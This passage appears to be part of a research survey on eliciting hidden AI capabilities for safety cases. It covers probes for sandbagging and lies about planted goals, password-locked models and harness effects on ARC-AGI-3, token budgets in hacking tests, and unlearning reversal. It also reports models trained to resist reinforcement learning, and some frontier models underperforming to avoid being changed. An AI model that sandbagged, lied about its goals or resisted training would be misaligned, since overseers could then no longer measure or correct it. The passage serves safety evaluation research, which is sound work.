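Follow-ups from 2026 show that a probe can easily learn the wrong thing. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes trained to tell a sandbagging model from the original also flagged about 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so they had learned to detect fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the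 design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. No single probe worked well for every kind of deception, and probes matched to one kind did better.

Better training data seems to help probes a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false, and tested them on models with planted goals. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. Their text gave no way to tell which, but a probe detected 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting.

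Those probes detect lies about goals, which are somewhat different from hidden abilities. A lie detector might catch a model that deliberately gives the wrong answer to a science question, because the model is stating something it believes to be false. But a model can deliberately fail to break into a computer without stating anything false. The red team in the auditing game chose some of its tests for this reason.

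Other researchers look for signs of underperformance itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of a matched reference model. The method strongly flagged a Gemma-2 model that had been deliberately made to underperform on multiple-choice questions, without anyone reading its answers. However, the testers had to think of including such questions.

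Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, in four models. They linked heads whose activity varied together, then sorted the heads into groups using four different methods. When they told a model to underperform, its heads became less connected within their groups, in all 16 combinations of model and method. The drops were small, from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections also recovered some of the hidden performance. However, the models were obeying an instruction to fail, and the researchers do not claim that the change in connections causes the underperformance.

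### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one model in 100 hides a dangerous ability, and a detector works as well as the best probe did on denials of planted goals, flagging 94% of the models that hide something and 3% of those that don't. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag about nine of the ten that hide an ability and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be false. A developer with a popular product to release would soon start explaining flags away, including some that were correct.

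Demanding fewer false alarms can sharply reduce how many cases a probe detects. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents caught 56.8% of cases when it was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even a 2% false alarm rate is high for an honest agent that takes many turns, because each turn can set off the alarm.

Asking a model doesn't reliably reveal whether it is hiding abilities. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports asking several models, including those from the auditing game, eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the honest model from which the red team had made Cedar, wrongly answered yes to three of them, including whether it had been trained to imitate a weaker model. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered yes to six. Cedar wrongly answered no when asked whether it was password-locked. Three other ordinary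 models made no false confessions. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the model, and a tester can't assume that a rate measured on one model holds for another.

### Planted and natural concealment

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the concealment. No one knows how closely it resembles concealment that a model might develop by itself during training.

Concealment that researchers plant may be easier to undo than concealment a model develops on its own. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that researchers added late in its training, and it has often just had extra training in the ability it hides. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the effect of timing on a very small model that learned a toy task. When they built in the lock from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as many demonstrations as when they added it afterwards, though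 still not many. Unlike a password-locked model, a model with its own reasons for underperforming might also adapt to the test, for example by doing well whenever it seemed to be in training and failing again later.

In other ways, planted concealment may be harder to find. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it never had to work out when or how, and its reasoning contained nothing incriminating. A model that had to make those decisions might write them down, as Mistral Large did. Taylor and colleagues add that Cedar may not really conceive of itself as sandbagging, which would leave less for probes and direct questions to detect. In the practice game, a model that had learned from explicit instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

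A naturally occurring case could also lack that conception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behaved with equal hostility. The probes detected the model whose internal activity showed a conflict between its actions and its statements, but missed the one that had come to justify its behaviour to itself.

These experiments are usually defended on the grounds that a method which fails on planted cases can't be trusted on natural ones. This is a good argument when the planted case is easier than the natural one. If adding noise can't unlock a model locked with a simple password, there is little reason to rely on it against a more deeply embedded lock. The argument is weaker when the planted case is harder. Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar, but it might still expose a model that has to plan its failures in writing. It is harder to generalise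 from a success in either case. One demonstration was enough to unlock both sandbagging models in the auditing game, but both came from the same original model and had the same kind of lock.

Researchers can narrow the gap by giving a model a reason to underperform without specifying how it should respond. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell the model in a note that it will lose abilities if it answers too many questions correctly. They count a wrong answer as sandbagging only if the model got the same question right without the note and a second model, reading the full transcript, judges the error deliberate. The first condition confirms the ability without a password. The second works only if the intention is visible in the transcript, which is becoming less safe to assume as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

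## Retesting with better prompts, tools and computing budgets

Faisal reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model's weights were the same both times. Poor software or a small computing budget can make a model score far below its ability, even if it isn't sandbagging. The 30 points between the two scores are an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what the model could have done with more effort from the testers.

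### What the adapted harness changed

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes many turns, so a player has to remember what it has worked out. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra wrote these notes in a dense shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and which plans were unfinished. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. In games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one.

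OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. On the public games, the model then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

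ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason for a leaderboard, but a safety case has to cover what users can do. OpenAI's customers already had both settings in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex, so the adapted score was more relevant to a safety case. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

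| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from a results page that doesn't name the harness, but it was presumably the adapted one.) The gap between the standard and adapted scores ranges from 16 to 48 points, so a tester couldn't have corrected the standard scores by adding a fixed amount to each. The ranking also changes, from Fable 5.2 leading on the standard harness to Astra leading with the adapted ones.

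Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of score. ARC Prize's results page gives a single ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model: 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first figure matches the standard harness and the second matches the adapted one. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticizes OpenAI's use of the higher score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, although ARC Prize had published both numbers that day.

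### Plotting score against effort

One retest can show that an earlier score was too low, but a tester needs scores at several levels of effort to see whether a model is close to its limit. Effort might be measured in tokens, attempts, money or the amount of reasoning requested. If the score is still rising at the highest level tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. More effort of the same kind probably won't raise the score much once it has levelled off.

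ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings, which provide a curve for each harness:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Cost with standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

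From the medium setting upwards, each step on the standard harness added less than the one before, with gains of 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. A tester who saw only the standard scores could reasonably have put the model's limit at around 65%. With the adapted harness, the same model scored 96.7% on the lowest setting. The standard scores levelled off because the harness limited what the model could remember, and raising the reasoning setting could not fix that.

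How testers measure effort also matters. The maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much as no reasoning, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves. Plotting the results against money would therefore make it look as if spending more makes the model worse. A tester who tried only the two lowest settings would have wrongly concluded that reasoning makes the model worse.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

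The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often AI agents solved its hacking exercises when given different token budgets per attempt. The agents solved about 8% of the exercises only when they could use at least ten million tokens, and some exercises took up to 50 million. A test with a limit below ten million would have recorded all of these as failures. The newest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million.

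AISI saw the same pattern in public tests, where raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* adds that models need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer. A fixed token cap therefore lowers scores most on the longest tasks, including many that matter for a safety case.

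AISI found that each doubling of the budget in the hacking tests added roughly the same number of percentage points. The success rate is about *a* + *b* log₂ *B*, where *B* is the budget and *b* is the gain per doubling. Suppose the hacking developer's model solves 20% of its exercises with one million tokens and gains four points per doubling. It would solve about 33% with ten million tokens and 47% with 100 million. Each tenfold increase adds about 13 points but takes ten times as many additional tokens as the previous one.

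If the developer's threshold is 60%, the model reaches it at about a billion tokens per attempt, assuming the line stays straight that far. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of work by AISI and Irregular, puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token budget at about $10, with a maximum of $60. At that average price, a billion tokens would cost about $200. A developer who capped the test at ten million tokens would report 33%, comfortably below the threshold, while an attacker willing to spend $200 per attempt could reach it.

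Testers also have to choose between longer attempts and more of them. A budget of 300 million tokens covers either 300 attempts at one million tokens each or six at 50 million. If all six long attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 39%, compared with 1% if all 300 short attempts fail. But the 1% bound applies only to attackers who stop at one million tokens per attempt, so the developer needs enough long attempts to cover attackers who use more.

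An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked may do better by starting again than by continuing a single attempt. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts that use 2.5 million tokens each, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success and use 50 million tokens in total. An effort curve should therefore include repeated attempts as well as longer ones.

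The summary of AISI's and Irregular's work also reports that older models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done and planned badly. Models released after November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. A developer who set the budget where last year's model levelled off would probably stop testing the new model while its score was still rising.

A set of exercises can be too easy to show whether a larger token budget improves a model's performance. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest exercises in its set of narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours. More tokens could hardly raise the scores, so scores that stayed flat as the budget grew would reflect a lack of harder exercises.

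### What a plateau can support

If a model's score levels off well below the maximum when tested over a wide range of computing budgets, this suggests that an attacker with the same model and tools would gain little by using more compute, at least up to the largest budget tested. A single failed test can't support that conclusion, because the tester may have given up too soon.

A curve can also look flat because the test is too small. With 100 exercises, a score of 40% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. If each doubling of the budget adds four points, a tester who doubles it only once could easily miss the gain. A tenfold increase would add 13 points, which is easier to detect, particularly if the tester uses the same exercises each time. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that success grows with the budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely, and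 that its "curves and plateaus could shift" with more data.

A plateau in scores, however precisely measured, applies only to the kind of effort the tester varied. GPT-6 Astra's scores were levelling off as ARC Prize raised the reasoning setting, but they jumped when ARC Prize changed how the model kept its memory. Tools can have a similar effect. The standard harness gave the model no way to run its own code, however much it reasoned. When ARC Prize let it do so in a more advanced harness called PRO-LONG, the model built software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for fighting and for predicting patrols.

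A tester can draw a curve for each harness and look for a plateau that appears in all of them. The case for a limit is stronger if the harnesses differ in memory, tools and planning method and the model still levels off at about the same score. It is stronger still if the transcripts show the same mistake each time. AISI has published an account of why it reads transcripts in its agent tests. In the July analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the two faulty settings after looking closely at the model's attempts, in which it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress.

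### When a filter looks like inability

A capable model may look incapable if it refuses a dangerous task or if a separate filter stops the task before the model can finish. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR asked testers to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals, that modest further work would remove.

Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 20 of the other 40. The overall score is 20%, but the model solved 50% of the exercises it was allowed to attempt. Reporting the 50% is better but still incomplete, because the filter probably blocks the exercises closest to real attacks, and the results on the other 40 don't show how well the model would have done on the blocked ones.

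Filters can distort an effort curve too. If the filter blocks the same 60 exercises every time, the score can't exceed 40%, however many tokens the model has. The curve would level off at or below 40%, and the plateau would look like a limit on the model's ability.

The error becomes more serious when a safety case relies on both inability and safeguards. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts without a filter, and the filter stops 90% of attempts at random. The public version then succeeds 5% of the time, but anyone who bypasses the filter still succeeds 50% of the time. A developer who treats the 5% as the model's ability and then credits the filter with stopping 90% of attempts will estimate a success rate of 0.5%, which is ten times too low because it counts the filter twice.

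The developer can avoid this by testing the model and the safeguards separately. Outside researchers who have only the public version can't do that, so when they report that a model failed a dangerous task, they should say how many failures were refusals or blocked requests.

### Giving evaluators an advantage

A developer's testers usually have a few weeks with a new model. Users have months or years, and there are far more of them. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC Prize competitions in 2026, which is more approaches than most developers could try before release.

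*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-source model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system had nine hours on a single graphics card and no internet access, so its builders had to compress the model heavily. For ARC-AGI-3, agents tested their guesses about a game's rules with short runs of moves. They kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which they could still consult after older parts of the conversation had disappeared. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, although the test conditions differed.

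Better software doesn't explain all of that score, because one of the team's selected entries for each competition used a model with further training. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together. A developer's testers who try each improvement separately might therefore see little gain and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

Testers can't match users in number or time, so they need advantages that users don't have. The developer can give them a model that doesn't refuse, turn off its filters, and pay for more computing than most attackers could afford. OpenAI did some of this in its early biology tests, giving experts a version of GPT-4 without the usual refusals. The developer could also let testers fine-tune the model slightly. If testers still can't get the model to succeed with these advantages, the developer has some reason to think that ordinary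 users will fail too.

These advantages cost money, and testing budgets are often tight. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had also changed its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. Scores from before that change may be too low, and a developer who cited them as evidence of what a model cannot do would be relying on a prompt that ARC Prize had replaced.

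### How large a margin

Even generous testing can't include harnesses that nobody has invented yet, so the developer also needs a margin between the model's best score and the threshold. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing such later improvements by how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among several answers, improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase.

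On those figures, a developer allowing for one typical improvement would have to show that a model trained with at least five times the computing power would stay below the threshold. Allowing for two might require a factor of 25 if their benefits multiply, though the benefits may overlap. The estimates are old and vary by task, so they are more useful as a warning about the size of the problem than as a rule for today's models.

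The developer can also use the effort curve to set a margin. In the earlier example, the hacking model would score about 43% with 50 million tokens, 17 points below the threshold. At four points per doubling, that margin covers an attacker who uses about 20 times as many tokens as the tester. It would not cover a 30-point gain from a change of harness, which GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on ARC-AGI-3. Gains on games may not carry over to hacking, but the developer would need evidence that they don't. The best evidence would come from trying several very different harnesses on the hacking exercises.

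## Retraining a model to find what it could do

Trying different harnesses leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a tester can also train the model on the dangerous task. If the model still fails, a bad prompt or a tendency to refuse is less likely to be the reason, so Clymer and colleagues count such a failure as strong evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Success after training is harder to interpret, because training can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already had. If the developer publishes the weights, this distinction matters less, because attackers can train the model too, and an ability that takes a week of training to add is part of the risk. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service, the score after training may overstate what users could get the model to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation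 bound risk?* separates two purposes of such tests. One is to estimate what people could achieve by modifying the model. The other is to estimate what the original model could do if something in deployment brought out behaviour that it did not show when tested.

### Demonstrations and scored attempts

Testers can train a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it worked examples, and each training step makes it more likely to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or judge scores them, and each step makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

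Demonstrations can help even if the model never succeeds by itself, but someone has to produce them, and the password-locking experiments showed that weak ones may leave much of an ability hidden. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, so the model can find solutions that no person would have written down. But it has to succeed sometimes. In one common version, the model tries each task several times, and the training signal for each attempt depends on its score minus the group's average. If every attempt fails, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and tries each task 16 times will succeed at least once on only about 1.6% of tasks. A score that stays flat during reinforcement learning can therefore mean either that the ability is missing or that successes were too rare for the model to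 learn from.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can train away its refusals, and OpenAI cannot recall it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore tried, before the release, to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

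The researchers relied mostly on reinforcement learning. They first trained the model until it almost never refused, which did not noticeably harm its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it on related tasks while it browsed the web. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

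In biology, the training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although some of the training had targeted that weakness.

Training made little difference in hacking. The gain on the professional exercises was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. Most of the model's failures came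 from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which are not specific to hacking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

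The argument is that retrained gpt-oss is roughly no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below the threshold. The experiments support the first claim fairly well. The second depends on OpenAI's earlier judgment of o3, a model that had outscored most virologists on a written test. If that judgment was wrong, the argument fails.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what attackers already had, since some other open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests. This comparison was cautious, because Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same dangerous training. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

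Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better software might correct some of the general failings that limited the model's hacking, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if it does. Repeated attempts might also help, since they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

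### Unlearning and how quickly training reverses it

A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability instead of showing that the model never had it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It often sharply lowers scores on tests of that knowledge, but the knowledge may still be in the weights even though the model no longer uses it.

Retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, but a tester who retrains the model on the removed facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on others. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts that it could not easily work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained it on 628 of them and asked about another 157. If unlearning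 had erased those 157 facts, retraining on the rest should not have brought them back.

Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get some right by guessing. If the original model got 70% right, guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% is far above that, so most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned model.

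To check that the retraining was not giving away answers, the researchers invented people and birth dates. A model that had never seen these dates was trained on some of them and got at most 31.2% of the rest right, which is close to guessing. They then taught a model the dates by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. This time, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Testing unlearning on recently planted facts may therefore overstate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

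Failing to recover a fact does not prove that the model no longer contains it. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not recover the rest. Their test also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing code would be hard to divide into independent halves, one for retraining the model and one for testing it.

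*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods using biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers tried to recover the knowledge by prompting the models and by tampering with their weights or internal activity. The table gives the accuracy of the original model and four unlearned versions, each named after its method.

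| Model | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, because the model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But fine-tuning with at most 16 steps and 128 examples raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model useful. A single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but it had left the model barely fluent.

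In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that, after two unlearning methods, training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's performance on the removed subject. A customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose might therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident.

Fine-tuning can also help a developer estimate what attackers could achieve with prompts alone. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it raised scores at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 unlearned models. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer could use the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might bring out, but the five exceptions show that a prompt can sometimes do better. All 65 models came from the same original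 model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

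They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, the method used to hide abilities in some of the sandbagging experiments.

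This was not much training in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, because the documents have to come from people with the right expertise.

The filtered models could also still use information supplied to them, and did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A developer can therefore cite filtering as evidence that a model does not know something, but not as evidence that it cannot help a user who already has the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less when the user could have found the same information by searching.

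Removing only part of the training data on a subject may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Gpt-oss presumably learned most of the same things from the remaining half.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about one billion parameters, a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, an unlearned one 0.15 million and one trained with the combined method 2.09 million. The combined method's advantage over filtering grew from about threefold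 in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Still, undoing the protection in the largest model took only about 0.01% as many tokens as the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining.

These filtered models gave way after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' model resisted 305 million, but the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of a medical paper, and a model might improve at that quickly by picking up the style. When Glarou and Jaggi did use medical questions, the model trained with the new method was still behind the merely filtered one after much longer fine-tuning. A developer who reports how much training a safeguard can withstand therefore also has to say what counted as recovery.

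Filtering also seems to hold up better in larger versions of some other models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring a filtered ability was harder in larger models, up to three billion parameters. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train filtered material back in fairly efficiently, although this would still be expensive for an attacker. If a company did so to serve trusted scientists, its earlier evidence that the model lacked this knowledge would no longer apply to the new version.

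Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that the absence of information about a subject does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and they construct an example that relearns in one step. This challenges the idea that filtered models are slow to retrain because they lack knowledge. Two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is *a* × *b*. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 gives the same output as *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, but the same small change to *b* moves the output ten times as far in the second case.

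Rosati and colleagues applied the same idea to O'Brien and colleagues' models, changing the weights without changing the answers. After 293 training steps, the original filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right, the adjusted one got 69.3% and the unfiltered model got 68.9%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was "simply" an artefact of how the weights represented the model. Their results do not quite support this. On questions outside the training set, the original filtered model scored 45.3%, the adjusted one 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so the adjustment closed only a little over half of the gap. These figures come from just three short runs, but the runs do show that the number of steps one attack needs is not a minimum for every attack.

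### When failed training sets an upper bound

Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to show before treating a retrained model's score as the most it can achieve. If the model might underperform on the test tasks, it must also be likely to underperform on the training tasks, where training can correct it. Underperforming must lower its training scores, and training must then remove the behaviour.

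The first condition can fail by chance when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, where training may never affect the model's performance on it. Random assignment works well with thousands of similar tasks, but developers rarely have thousands of dangerous ones.

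Underperforming leads to worse scores only if the testers know what good performance looks like. A model may do best with a strategy that no human would demonstrate. Redwood Research gives the example of AI research tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it worse at the tasks. Reinforcement learning might find the agent's best strategy, but there may be too many possible strategies to search.

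Training can also be too inefficient to remove the behaviour. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. Rare failures are particularly hard to remove because they barely affect the average score. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000, training may do little to correct it, even if the safety case is about that task.

Fine-tuning might not be able to reveal some abilities. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns on the job by updating an internal memory while its weights stay the same. A model trained to do this over days might also be able to do it over a month. Developers cannot use training to measure how well it does so if they cannot train it on month-long attempts. This is speculative, but it would matter most for the long, independent projects that worry safety researchers.

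Redwood Research nevertheless expects training to remove most deliberate underperformance, because a model should need few examples to learn something as simple as "do not sandbag". The experiments with planted abilities mostly support this. But in those experiments the researchers already knew how well the models could perform, which they cannot know for an ability nobody has observed.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

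Reinforcement learning depends on a model's own attempts, so a model could influence the result by avoiding attempts that would earn a reward. To test this, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained versions of the model Qwen3-14B to underperform on certain coding or biology tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the lost performance.

On one coding benchmark, a model that had only been told to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform stayed well below it for more than 500. On another, the trained model passed about 20% of the checks when a cue suggested a safety test and about 65% otherwise, and reinforcement learning failed to close the gap. In biology, the researchers rewarded correct answers, but the model became less accurate on questions with the cue while improving on those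 without it. A developer who saw only the results with the cue could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly restored the hidden abilities. In biology, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. In coding, recovery took about 100 steps of training on good solutions selected from a smaller model's work. Partial credit also made reinforcement learning harder to resist, because attempts that pass different numbers of checks earn different rewards, and training can use those differences even when no attempt is fully correct.

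The experiment shows that such resistance is possible, but not that current models would attempt it. Jang and colleagues deliberately trained the models to resist, and used only one model family and one reinforcement learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm or a longer run might have succeeded. In their chain of thought, the models also wrote about underperforming, and monitors could reliably detect these models.

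Jang and colleagues then looked for similar reasoning in leading models. The models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed when a prompt told them only that they were in training. In another test, 12 models instead found information about their training in files. An AI judge classified 17.9% of responses as underperforming to avoid being changed when the models had the least information, and 23.3% when they had the most. The researchers conclude that current models do not underperform in this way spontaneously, which fits the first result better than the second. However, underperforming in one conversation is much easier than doing so consistently through hundreds of training steps.

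This matters for the gpt-oss decision because Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning. In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, so it was not resisting completely, though it could have held back some ability. In hacking, its scores barely moved, which is also consistent with resistance. But supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, which does not depend on what the model tries, did not help either. It is therefore more likely that the model lacked the ability, or that the small training sets and simple harness limited its scores.

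When reinforcement learning stalls, other developers can make the same check by training the model on some good solutions and seeing whether its score rises sharply. They can do this only for tasks that a person or another model can already solve.

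## Searching for abilities nobody thought to test

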